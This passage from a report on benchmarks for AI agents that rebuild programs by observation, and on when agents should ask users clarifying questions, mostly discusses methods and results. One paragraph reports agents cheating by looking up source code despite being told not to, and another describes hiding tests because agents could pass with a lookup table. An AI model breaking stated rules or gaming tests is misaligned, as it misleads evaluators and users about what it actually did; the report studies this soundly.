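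Once one rule is left, the agent tests it on extreme cases. An Expert board has 480 squares and 99 mines, so a player can plant 199 flags. Under the rule, the display should then read −100, which doesn't fit in its three digits. The agent should save the input and whatever the original shows as a test, which it can run on its copy later and again after every change.

*ProgramBench Vetted*, an account of this kind of work by the testing firm Vetto, describes a sequence of probing, forming a hypothesis, implementing it, comparing and revising. The agent starts building before it has finished testing because further testing takes less effort with a working copy. The agent can send thousands of random inputs to both programs and examine only the ones that produce different outputs.

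People worked this way long before coding agents existed. Wine's programmers reproduce Windows largely by watching how it behaves. For example, when Smith patched Wine's Minesweeper in 2008, Smith worked out when the clock should start by trying the game in Windows XP.

A few safe starts on the crowded custom board that Smith's notes describe are strong evidence that the game protects the first click from mines. The same result on a 9×9 board with 10 mines would prove very little, because an unprotected click there is safe about seven times in eight.

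That test can't show how Windows keeps the first click safe, because the click is safe whether the program moves a mine out of the way, as Microsoft's does, or lays the mines afterwards, as Smith's does. To find out which method Windows used, someone would have to click elsewhere first, open the top left corner second, and count the explosions over many games. On the old Beginner board, Microsoft's method mines that corner nearly twice as often as Smith's, so 100 games would usually be enough to tell the two apart. An agent can automate this, though few players would bother to do it themselves.

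Wine's developers write small test programs to record what they learn about the functions that Windows offers to other programs. They run these tests on both real Windows and Wine, and treat the Windows result as correct. If Wine still gives a different result, they can mark the test as a known failure, which keeps the finding on record until someone fixes the code.

Even a careful observation applies only to the edition the observer ran, as with Smith's change to the size of the Beginner board.

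Random inputs soon reveal common behaviour but tend to miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears for a fraction *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* random runs all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, which is roughly 3/*q*:

| How often the behaviour appears | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
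| 1 input in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million |

The last row is the fault that keeps Minesweeper's clock running after a win. An agent would be unlikely to find it without already suspecting it. For most programs, the documentation is the best guide to what to try, because it lists the commands and options. Combinations of options are harder to cover. A tool with 20 on/off options has over a million possible settings, which is too many to test, but it has only 190 pairs of options, so an agent can test every pair.

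### Rebuilding command-line programs

Command-line programs take typed commands and usually reply in text, so an agent can run them many times and a script can grade the copy. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 open-source command-line programs, from small utilities to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. Each agent received the finished program and its user documentation, but no source code or internet access. It could run the program's file but not read it, and it had to write a new program, in any language, that behaved the same way.

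The researchers marked the results with *hidden tests*, which check a program's behaviour and which the agent cannot see while it builds. Another agent wrote these tests by *fuzzing* the original, or running it with many different inputs, and turning the outputs into checks. This second agent could read the source code. It also measured which lines its tests had run and wrote more tests to reach the others. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests covered about 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests.

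A test is worthless if a program that does nothing useful can pass it. Without quality checks, a dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests. An automatic search for weak tests cut that to 3.7%, and the researchers deleted the tests the dummy program still passed.

The agent that wrote the tests therefore had a map of each program, which the builder lacked. Yang, Lieret and colleagues argue that the tests are still fair, because the builder could discover any tested behaviour by running the same command on the original. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. But the median program has 770 tests, and the builder doesn't know which commands they contain.

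At release in May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for even one program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026), one of the researchers, reported that GPT 5.5 had solved the first task at two reasoning settings, using C at one and Python at the other. None of these results cover the strongest models of late 2026.

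The release study is still useful as a record of how agents explore. Yang, Lieret and colleagues sorted the actions of four models by type. Running or inspecting the original made up 23% to 34% of actions, and writing code made up 38% to 49%. The models differed most in how long they kept going. GPT 5.4 used a median of 17 commands per program and usually wrote nearly all its code in one step. In 39.5% of its attempts, it never changed a file it had created. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands and kept checking the original as it wrote.

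More commands did not guarantee a better copy. Opus 4.7 used fewer than Sonnet, with a median of 157, but brought more programs close to completion. Even Sonnet probably ran the original only a few hundred times per program. That many random inputs would have been enough to find a behaviour that appears once in 100 inputs, but not one that appears once in 2,000.

Time was seldom the problem, since the agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of attempts, before reaching the limit of six hours or 1,000 steps. Most stopped comparing the copy with the original when they could have continued.

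The researchers also gave four of the models internet access and told them cheating was against the rules. A panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the original's source code. Blanchard's helper agents did much the same when they fetched the old chardet files. The judges disagreed on about half the tasks, so the rates are rough, but they support blocking the internet when the aim is to measure how well a model learns by observation.

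Models without internet access can still reuse code they remember. As a partial check, the researchers had the models write each program in a different language from the original, which makes remembered code harder to reuse. Scores fell for Opus 4.7 and its predecessor but rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models, perhaps because the rule pushed them towards languages they handle better. Remembered code may have helped some models, but this result does not suggest that it explains the scores in general.

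The research group Epoch AI developed a stricter benchmark, *MirrorCode*, with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent can run each of 25 original programs with any arguments, and it gets documentation and example inputs. It can also run some of the tests on its own copy at any time. The agent solves a task only if its copy matches the original's text output exactly on every test, so the copy has to reproduce incidental behaviour too. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, because an agent that could see them all might build a table of inputs and right answers and pass without writing the program.

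One of the 25 is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing only on an edge case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations.

Gotree is unsolved under the benchmark's rule. The copy would be complete for most biologists, but someone who relies on the date command could get a wrong result and have no reason to suspect it. Users can't tell from a 99.95% pass rate whether the failure affects them, so the agent should tell them which test failed as well as how many passed.

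Opus 4.7 seldom got near this standard on ProgramBench, where an attempt cost $3.81 on average. The comparison is loose because gotree is a single program that its benchmark's makers picked out as a success, but the visible tests may explain some of the difference. An agent that sees a test fail knows its copy is unfinished, whereas a ProgramBench agent had to decide for itself when it had compared its copy with the original enough. An agent whose user asks for a Trello clone has to make the same decision. Writing tests from its own observations, as Wine's developers do, can help.

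Because the target programs are open source, models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed. On its leaderboard, agents also write each of the 15 larger programs in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. They get up to seven days per attempt but have not fully solved *MirrorCode*.

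### Keeping a record of what the agent saw

An agent that works for hours can lose what it learned at the start. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that runs it condenses the earlier part of the session, and an observation that seemed minor may disappear. The agent may also start writing code before it has explored the original enough.

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent both problems by dividing the work between separate sessions. First, an analyst agent reads the documentation, runs the original and writes a report of how it behaves, without touching any code. An implementer, which cannot run the original, then builds a program from the report. Next, the analyst runs the two programs side by side and lists the differences for the implementer to work through. The cycle allows five rounds of building. If a round's code does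 not compile, the system retries, and if it fails again, the system goes back to the last version that worked.

The researchers tested this arrangement on ProgramBench against Claude Code working in one continuous session. The figures are the average share of tests passed:

| Model | One session | Separate sessions, five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.87% | 55.71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with extra training on such tasks | 42.84% | 56.25% |
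| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.68% | 58.97% |

The smaller model gained about 21 points, putting it above the 50.9% that Opus 4.7 had scored with simpler agent software. DeepSeek gained barely one point. A model that already keeps track of its observations presumably gains less from written reports, but two models are too few to establish that.

The specially trained Qwen model seems to have improved by returning to the original, listing the differences and fixing them. Exploring in one session and building in another made almost no difference on its own. With one round of building, the model passed 43.49% of the tests, compared with 42.84% when it did everything in a single session. It passed 54.13% with three rounds and 56.25% with five.

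More rounds also mean more work, and a single session told to compare and revise five times might have done as well, but the experiment did not test this. Separate sessions also have the drawback that the implementer knows only what the analyst wrote down. Any behaviour the analyst saw but thought unimportant is missing from the first version, much as DNV's developers missed the red marks on the surveyors' checklists.

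The extra rounds improved the copies, but hardly any were finished. Qwen fully solved 0.5% of the tasks with or without the extra rounds, and DeepSeek solved none. Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed isn't the share of the program that works, because a single failed test can point to a basic flaw.

### When the agent has only the screen

Most people who ask for a copy of a program want something graphical. In *SWE-Recreation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 54 real applications for an agent to copy, including Trello and Minesweeper. Of these, 28 are websites and 26 are Android apps. The agent sees screenshots and acts with a pointer and keyboard. It cannot read the page's code, the network traffic or any stored data. It decides for itself what to explore and when to stop, then builds a copy and checks it before handing it in.

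The benchmark has 1,446 hidden requirements, each with a sequence of steps and an expected outcome. A person used each application and took 20 to 40 screenshots, GPT-6-Astra drafted a checklist of requirements from these, and a second person checked the draft against the application. About one requirement in five concerns whether a change, such as a new card order on a Trello board, survives a reload or restart. The benchmark leaves out behaviour that one machine cannot reproduce, such as payments or several people editing at once.

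GPT-6-Astra also marks the copies, working through each requirement on screen. A requirement earns 1 point if the copy fully meets it, 0.5 if it partly does, 0.25 for a placeholder and 0 if it is broken. Appearance and wording do not count, so the scores leave open how alike people would find the two programs. The headline measure is *weighted fidelity*:

weighted fidelity = total points / number of requirements

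Two further measures try to separate exploring from building. A judge looks at a sample of screenshots from the agent's exploration and decides which requirements the agent reached, meaning that it saw at least part of the relevant behaviour. Leaving out requirements with no judgement,

exploration coverage = requirements reached / requirements judged

discovery-to-implementation rate = points earned on reached requirements / requirements reached

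Suppose an application has ten requirements and the agent reaches four. Its copy fully meets two of those four, partly meets one and fails one. It also partly meets two requirements that the agent never reached. Exploration coverage is 4/10, or 0.4. The discovery-to-implementation rate is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Weighted fidelity is 3.5/10, or 0.35.

Xu and colleagues tested five systems, each a model with its own agent software, on 42 of the applications:

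| Model | Weighted fidelity | Requirements fully met | Exploration coverage | Discovery-to-implementation rate | Exploration actions per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.530 | 22.9% | 0.377 | 0.598 | 134 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.472 | 18.9% | 0.352 | 0.560 | 168 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.362 | 13.5% | 0.259 | 0.459 | 103 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 0.352 | 13.4% | 0.349 | 0.445 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 5.2% | 0.187 | 0.423 | 59 |

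Although Kimi scored 0.530, its copies fully met fewer than a quarter of the requirements and partly met another 52%. For example, a user might be able to create a task but not edit it.

The two systems that explored most also scored highest, and across all runs weighted fidelity rose with exploration coverage (correlation 0.53). This doesn't prove that exploring more would have helped the others, because an application that is easy to explore may also be easy to build. One exception was GPT-6-Sol, which reached about as many requirements as DeepSeek with fewer than half the actions, but scored much lower on the ones it reached. Its main weakness relative to DeepSeek seems to be what it did after seeing a behaviour.

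The figures also imply that copies earned many points for behaviour the agent was not seen to explore. If *c* is exploration coverage, *d* the discovery-to-implementation rate and *u* the average points on requirements the agent did not reach, then weighted fidelity is

*F* = *cd* + (1 − *c*)*u*

For Kimi this gives *u* of about 0.49, against 0.60 for the requirements it reached. The estimate is rough because each figure is an average over applications and some coverage data are missing. There are two likely explanations. The coverage judge was given only a sample of screenshots and could have missed some of the agent's exploration. The agent could also have filled the gaps from memory and guesses based on the genre, which would be easy for a site as familiar as YouTube. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in copied games, where agents earned many of their points for gameplay they had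 never seen.

#### Browsing and automation

Results varied widely with the type of behaviour. On the 16 websites in the test, the five systems averaged 0.487 on requirements about browsing and navigation and 0.058 on those about automation. An automation is a rule that runs on a schedule or when something happens, such as one that moves a card when someone completes its checklist. The judge found no evidence that any system had reached any of the automation requirements.

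An agent comes across browsing just by using a site, but it has to look for automation, set up a rule, and then trigger the event or wait for the scheduled time. With 60 to 170 actions for a whole application, an agent might never get to automation.

The contrast is less general than it looks, because only two of the websites have automation requirements. Of the 36 requirements for Trello, 26 concern automation, which helps explain why the systems averaged only 0.126 on it. The score is weak evidence of whether a copy would keep a team's cards in order. A low-scoring copy could satisfy a team that never sets up automation rules, though a team that depends on them could not use it at all.

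With mathematical tools, the systems had trouble reproducing even the behavior they had explored. The judge found evidence that they had explored 31.7% of the requirements about mathematical relationships, such as keeping a point where two lines cross when the user moves one of them. They earned only a third of the available points on those they had explored. All five systems scored close to the average of 0.203 on Desmos Geometry, a tool for making such drawings. Two had apparently explored its requirement about a chain of intersections, but none of the copies met it.

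#### How far to trust the scores

Each system tried each application only once, so a gap as small as the one between GLM and GPT-6-Sol (0.010) could easily reverse in a second run. Each result also depends on both the model and its agent software, and a different pairing might do better.

An AI judge assigned the grades. Four experts in graphical interfaces reviewed 20 samples of its grading and agreed with more than 95% of the grades, which is encouraging but a small check on 5,555 grades. The same model drafted the checklists, so a behaviour it tends to overlook could be missing from both the requirements and the grading. Fifteen requirements for one website, the image tool Squoosh, had titles or steps that contradicted the expected result.

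Exploration coverage is the least certain of the measures. A positive judgement may mean only that the agent opened the right menu, and a negative one means that the sampled screenshots contain no evidence of exploration. There may therefore have been a few attempts at automation that the screenshots missed, even though its coverage is listed as zero.

#### Looking underneath the screen

RecreationWorld, a set of environments that Alibaba Token Hub published in 2026, also lets agents explore a running original. Xu and colleagues say its agents can inspect the program's internals with code and software tools. They limited their own benchmark to the screen because every application has one, while structured access is often missing or unusable.

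An agent with tools can list the buttons on a page without hovering over each one, and may be able to see whether a click saved anything. It should therefore miss less, although it still has to work out what the buttons are for. SWE-Recreation's scores are probably too low for an agent with these tools, but measuring the difference would require testing the same agents on the same applications with and without them.

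A user who is free to choose should normally give the agent the tools, unless they need an independent copy for legal reasons. Reading a program's internals raises the same problem as reading chardet's source files.

### Where a detail gets lost

Xu and colleagues distinguish three reasons a copy can lack a behaviour: the agent never discovered it, saw it but misread it, or understood it but built it wrongly. Each failure calls for a different remedy.

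An agent copying Trello that only drags cards from one list to another may not find out that people can also reorder them within a list. Exploring at random for longer is a slow way to find such details. The agent would do better to list the things on the screen (boards, lists, cards, labels) and try each basic action on each of them: create, move, edit, delete and undo. The help pages can describe other actions that the screen does not suggest.

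Another agent might drag a card to the top, see it stay there, and conclude that Trello has rearranged the display for this one user. The screen looks the same whether Trello has saved the new order for everyone or only changed the current page. Reloading the page shows whether the order was saved, and opening the board from a second account shows whether it is shared. As with Smith's crowded minefield, the agent needs a test whose result depends on which explanation is right.

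A third agent might record the rule correctly and then write code that saves each card's list but not its position. To catch this bug, it needs to drag a card in its own copy and reload. Looking at Trello again would not help, because the agent's record of what Trello does is already correct.

The published measures only partly separate these cases. Low exploration coverage suggests that the agent did not discover enough. A low discovery-to-implementation rate could come from misreading or faulty implementation, so the cause of the poor results on mathematical tools is unclear. The cause of the lost point on gotree is also unclear, since the agent may never have tried the edge case, or may have seen the right output and failed to reproduce it.

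Written notes would make the cause of an error in the copy easier to find. If an agent records each rule before it builds, as the analyst does in ProgramGym, a developer can compare the notes with the original and the copy. A rule missing from the notes suggests that the agent didn't explore the original enough, and a wrong rule suggests that it misread what it saw. If the rule is correct but the copy doesn't follow it, the problem is probably in the code. The agent can make the same comparison before it hands over the program.

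Notes also help the agent choose what to explore when it can't explore everything. Almost any team will care what happens when a Trello board is reloaded, and the agent can test that in five minutes. Exploring automation might take an hour, which is wasted if the user's team doesn't use it. The agent can see from Trello's screens that automation exists, but it can't tell from a fresh account whether the team relies on it.

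## Deciding which details to ask about

When neither memory nor the original settles a detail, such as whether a team needs Trello's automation, the agent can ask the user or pick a default and continue. Asking takes some of the user's time, but correcting a wrong default later may take more.

### Comparing a question with a default

The agent should ask about a detail when it expects the answer to save the user more time than the question takes. The expected saving is the expected loss from the agent's best default minus the expected loss that would remain after the answer. *Expected loss* is the average loss across the things the user might want, weighted by how likely each one is. Loss is measured here in minutes of the user's time, a convenient unit because both questions and mistakes take time.

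Let *w* be what the user wants, *d* the agent's choice, and *L*(*d*, *w*) the loss when the agent chooses *d* for a user who wants *w*. Without asking, the best the agent can do is

*L*₀ = min over *d* of Σ P(*w*) *L*(*d*, *w*)

If it asks and hears the answer *a*, its probabilities change to P(*w* | *a*), and it may choose differently. Averaged over the possible answers, the loss is then

*L*₁ = Σ P(*a*) × [min over *d* of Σ P(*w* | *a*) *L*(*d*, *w*)]

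The difference, *L*₀ − *L*₁, is the *expected value of information*. The question is worth asking if this value is greater than the burden of asking it, *c*. The value can't be negative if the agent's probabilities are sound, because the agent can ignore the answer.

The figures in the next three cases are made up. In the first, a user wants a Trello clone for a small team, and the agent has to decide whether each member needs a separate account. It estimates an 80% chance that separate accounts are right. A wrong guess would take the user 10 minutes to notice, explain and wait for a fix, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes. The agent should ask, because the question takes only 1 minute and the user certainly knows the answer, which eliminates the risk of a wrong guess.

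In the second case, the agent doesn't know whether new cards should appear at the top or the bottom of a list. It is again 80% sure, but it can add a setting, so a wrong guess wastes only the 2 minutes it takes to find and change the setting. The expected loss is 0.4 minutes, less than the time lost by asking. The agent should choose, and mention the choice and the setting when it hands over the program, because a user who doesn't know about the setting may ask for a rebuild, which brings the loss back up to 10 minutes. Each setting also takes up space and needs testing, and a program with a setting for every uncertain detail is tiresome to use.

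The third case is chording in Minesweeper. Suppose half of all players would miss it and lose 10 minutes, and the other half would never notice it. Leaving it out has an expected loss of 5 minutes, and including it has almost none. The agent can't tell which half a particular user belongs to, but it would include chording whatever the user answered, so asking has no value. The agents in the Ars Technica test that left chording out should have included it without asking.

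With two options and a user who certainly knows the answer, the rule reduces to a threshold. The agent should ask if the chance that its default is wrong is greater than *c* divided by the cost of a wrong guess. For a question that costs 1 minute:

| Cost of a wrong guess | Ask unless the default is at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 98.3% |
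| 8 hours | 99.8% |

### One question that settles many details

The details of a copy tend to come in sets. In the earlier made-up figures for Tetris, 75% of users wanted modern rules, 15% wanted the NES game and 10% wanted the Game Boy game, so modern rules are the best default. They differ from both older games in five ways: holding, wall kicks, piece order, lock delay and instant drop.

Suppose each wrong detail takes the user a minute to fix. If the agent has a 25% chance of being wrong about the hold button, the expected loss is a quarter of a minute, which is less than the minute it would take to ask. The same is true of each of the other four details. But a user who wanted an older game would find all five wrong, so one question about the version can settle them all. The expected loss across the five is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 minutes, and the height of the Game Boy's grid adds 0.1, for a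 total of 1.35. "Which Tetris did you play?" is therefore worth asking, even though a question about any single detail is not.

An agent does better to ask first about the fact that determines many of the details, usually the version or the purpose, than to work through the details one by one. After each answer, it should reconsider which questions are still worth asking. For example, if the user says they are practising for NES tournaments, the agent no longer needs to ask most of the remaining questions.

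People sometimes answer a specific question more reliably than a broad one. Players mix up the consoles they owned, so some will confidently name the wrong one. Asking whether they remember setting a piece aside for later would distinguish people who played a modern version from the rest, without requiring them to name the edition.

### Asking as a move in a game

This rule is a small case of a more general model in alignment theory. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes helping someone as a game played by a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the payoff for both. It contains a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants and is known only to the human. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible values of θ. At each step, both players see the state of the world, both act, and each sees what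 the other did.

Later work calls this an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits Fern and colleagues, who proposed a version in 2014 called "hidden-goal MDPs". Their version treated the human as part of the robot's environment, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player who has their own reasons to teach the robot.

Asking is one of the robot's possible actions. In one of the paper's examples, a robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the puffy steam symbol is for. It doesn't need a separate reward for curiosity, because its only goal is better coffee and the answer should help it make that. For the same reason, it doesn't ask when no answer would change what it does.

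The paper also proves that the players can act optimally using only the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. So in principle, a coding agent needs up-to-date probabilities about what the user wants, but it doesn't need to remember how the conversation produced them.

The human's choices in the game matter too. In another of the paper's examples, the human makes two items of stationery while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes the human chose this way, it learns only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead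 makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

A user who adds "like on my old Game Boy" also puts slightly more effort into the request so that the agent will draw the right conclusion. An agent should therefore give weight to details that the user didn't need to mention.

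Nobody can solve assistance games exactly at any realistic size. Treating the two players as a single decision-maker makes the problem exponentially easier than the general case, but it remains hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes planning as intractable while a robot is running, and finds exact solutions only for problems in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the two players meet repeatedly. Its fast algorithms achieve close to 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn. No fast algorithm can guarantee more unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different are the same.

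The rule for a single question avoids most of this by counting only the benefit of the next answer. It is easy to use as a result, but it can undervalue a question whose answer is useful only when combined with the answer to another.

### Objections to the rule

The agent doesn't know exactly how likely its default is to be right, how long this user will take to answer, or how annoying a missing account system would be. For many decisions, rough estimates are enough. In the accounts example, the agent should ask the user about accounts even if its default is 80% likely to be right, and a precise estimate matters only near 90%. A company that runs a coding agent can also measure some of these things, such as how long users take to reply and how often they reverse a given default. *Clarification Budgets* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, argues that the burden of a question and the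 harm of a wrong default are facts about the product and belong in a policy layer around the model. A model told only to "ask when uncertain" has to guess them, and so behaves inconsistently. The post is an opinion piece, but its argument seems right.

Overconfidence is harder to deal with. An agent that is 99% sure about the accounts calculates an expected loss of 0.1 minutes and builds without asking. If the true probability is 80%, the agent has followed the rule correctly but made the wrong decision. The calculation can't expose this error, so the agent's confidence should be checked against outside evidence, such as how often earlier users corrected the same default.

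Some users can't answer reliably. If the user's reply about accounts is right nine times in ten, an agent that follows it builds the wrong thing 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 1 minute. The question itself takes another minute, so the total is 2 minutes, the same expected loss as guessing. If the reply is right only eight times in ten, the question is worthless, because a reply that contradicts the default leaves the two options equally likely and the agent has no reason to abandon the default.

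A question about frame timings in Tetris would fall well below that level for almost everyone. The remedy is to ask about things the user has experienced, and to accept "I don't mind" as a reply so that users don't invent a preference to be polite. Some researchers train models to do this. According to *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the method in *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) considers both whether a question is relevant to the task and whether the user can answer it.

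Each additional question also burdens the user more than the last. By the sixth, the user may be skimming or may have gone to another tool. The rule can account for this by assigning a larger burden to each successive question. Suppose an agent has five unrelated questions whose answers would save 6, 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 minutes. If each question's burden is equivalent to 1 minute, the agent should ask the first four. If the burden is 1 minute for the first question, 2 for the second and 3 for the third, it should ask only the first two, since the third would save just 2.5 minutes. A fixed limit on the number of questions is a cruder way to get the same effect.

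Timing also affects how much trouble a question causes. A user who has just typed a request is still at the keyboard and can answer a short list of questions easily. If the agent asks an hour later, the user may be away, and the work may stop until they return. But if the agent asks everything at the start, the user may read questions that the answer to another would have made unnecessary.

### Finding the questions

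Before the agent can use the rule to compare questions, it has to think of them. In one example from *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, coding models receive a request to "organize" some items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting them, and if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the items' structure and how to handle their IDs, and took three turns to ask about order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the items by ID in ascending order.

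#### Disagreement among drafts

One way to find details the request leaves open is to have a model write the program several times and compare how the versions behave. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that a model given a clear request tends to write programs that behave alike even when their code differs. If the request is unclear, the programs are likely to behave differently.

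One system decides whether to ask a question by sampling several programs for the same request and running them all on the same test inputs. A model writes some of these inputs, and the system makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. If every output matches, the system asks nothing. Otherwise, the model compares the programs, identifies where they disagree, and writes a question about it. For "write a function to sort a list", some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the system asks which the user wants. In a trial with ten people, answers to such questions raised the share of problems that GPT-4 solved from 71% to 81%.

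The method has two weaknesses for someone copying a program. Drafts can disagree because one of them has a bug, and the system then asks about a request that was already clear. Drafts can also agree because they share the same wrong default. If every draft of Minesweeper lacks chording, comparing them will not reveal the omission. In the *TESTJACK* audit, all seven solutions to the monitoring task made the same choice, so comparing them would not have produced a question.

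The proportions among the drafts also reflect the model more than the user. If eight drafts in ten sort upwards, that doesn't mean 80% of users want that. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues treat what the user wants and what the model predicts as separate kinds of uncertainty. They calculate uncertainty about what the user wants over the settings that a tool accepts and their possible values.

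Uncertainty can also be a misleading training target. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes rewarding a model for questions that narrow down the user's goal and make its later actions more reliable. The second condition is essential, because a question about chording would tell the agent a good deal about the player without changing what it should do.

#### A second agent that looks for gaps

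In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) use one agent to write code and another to look for missing information and decide when the user's input is needed. They separate these roles because current agents have mostly learned to finish tasks alone. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed from the tasks, this setup solved 69.4% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which fits the rule if complex tasks have more ways to go wrong. The model still decides by its own judgement, without explicitly estimating how much harm a wrong guess would do.

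#### Testing whether the answer matters

CONTRA, which Fang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests each question before asking it. It works in three stages.

The first stage collects candidate questions. In each round, a model proposes questions twice, once with the existing list and once without it, and then merges any that overlap. The search ends when two rounds in a row add nothing new or when it reaches a fixed limit. The model also writes two plausible answers to every question.

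The second stage discards questions that are unrelated to the program's required behaviour or that the request already answers. To reject a question as already answered, the model must point to the words in the request that answer it. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as the result for an answer if at least two of the three programs written for that answer produce it. The question is kept only if the two answers give different results on at least one input. Requiring two programs to agree reduces the chance of mistaking a bug in one program for a real difference.

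In the last stage, the model picks the next question or stops, based on the remaining questions and the user's replies so far.

In Minesweeper, a candidate question might be whether planting a flag starts the clock. If the player plants a flag and waits five seconds, the clock shows 5 under one answer and 0 under the other, so the question is worth asking. A question about whether to store the board as a list or a grid can be dropped, because the player sees the same game either way.

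The researchers compared CONTRA with three other approaches on 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones. *Direct prompting* simply tells the model that it may ask. No method could ask more than five questions per task. Each incomplete task came with a list of the key questions, and GPT-4o judged which of them the method had asked. *Precision* is the share of a method's questions that matched a key question it had not already covered, *recall* is the share of key questions it asked, and F1 combines the two. The last column gives more credit for asking key questions early. The figures are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

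| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Early questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% | 20.6% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% | 26.0% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% | 38.3% |

ClarifyGPT's low precision is consistent with the concern about bugs in the drafts. Direct prompting has the opposite weakness, low coverage. When GPT-5.5 was prompted this way, 59% of its questions were worth asking, but they covered only 15% of the key ones. CONTRA did best overall, but fewer than half of its questions were worth asking, and it missed most of the key ones.

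The behaviour test accounts for less of the improvement than its prominence suggests. Much of the improvement apparently comes from noticing what the user has already said. When the researchers removed the behaviour test with GPT-5-mini, F1 fell from 35.4% to 32.6%, although recall rose. Removing the check for answers already in the request lowered F1 more, to 29.1%, and removing the last stage, in which the model takes account of earlier replies, lowered it most, to 26.7%.

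Better questions also made little difference to the programs. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA asked more than twice as many of the key questions as direct prompting did, yet the share of incomplete tasks solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini, it rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Perhaps the models' defaults were often right anyway, or the models didn't use the answers properly. The list of key questions doesn't show which explanation is right, because it weights every question equally, regardless of how much a wrong guess would affect the program.

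CONTRA's test has a similar limit when compared with the rule. A question is rarely worth asking if no answer would change how the program behaves, though the student who wants readable code is an exception. But a change in behaviour isn't enough to justify a question. A question about chording would pass the test because games with and without it behave differently, yet the agent should simply include it. A question about where Windows puts the mine it moves from the first click could also pass, though very few players care.

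For a reference request, the check for existing answers would also need to change. CONTRA looks for answers in the words of the request, but "make me Minesweeper" specifies almost nothing by itself, so whether blank areas spread diagonally would look like an open question. The agent should check the original first and ask the user only about details the original can't settle.

Testing each question takes six programs, so a faster version tests a question only when it is about to ask it. This cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 hardly changed for three of the models, but it fell from 50.5% to 35.7% with Gemini.

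#### Reporting a choice instead of asking

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that reviews the agent's choices after it has written the code. This suits the second case, in which the agent should choose and say so. In their demonstration, a developer asks the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to Requests, a Python library that fetches web pages. The agent adds it and reports success. The plugin then lists five decisions the agent made. One concerns another library, urllib3. Brotli support needs urllib3 version 1.25, but Requests still accepts version 1.21.1, so people with an older version would get no Brotli support and no warning.

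The researchers tried the plugin on 40 small tasks from real projects. Without it, 2.9% of the decisions in the agent's final messages came with an explanation of what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what the alternatives were. With the plugin, 46.3% did. Some improvement was almost certain, because the plugin's report is designed to cover all three, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the code, reviewed it and graded the reports. The separate review gave a more informative result. It alone found 44% of the decisions the plugin identified, which were missing from the agent's own account, since an agent can't mention a choice it didn't notice making. The study did not measure whether developers who read the reports caught mistakes any sooner.

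### What developers tell their models

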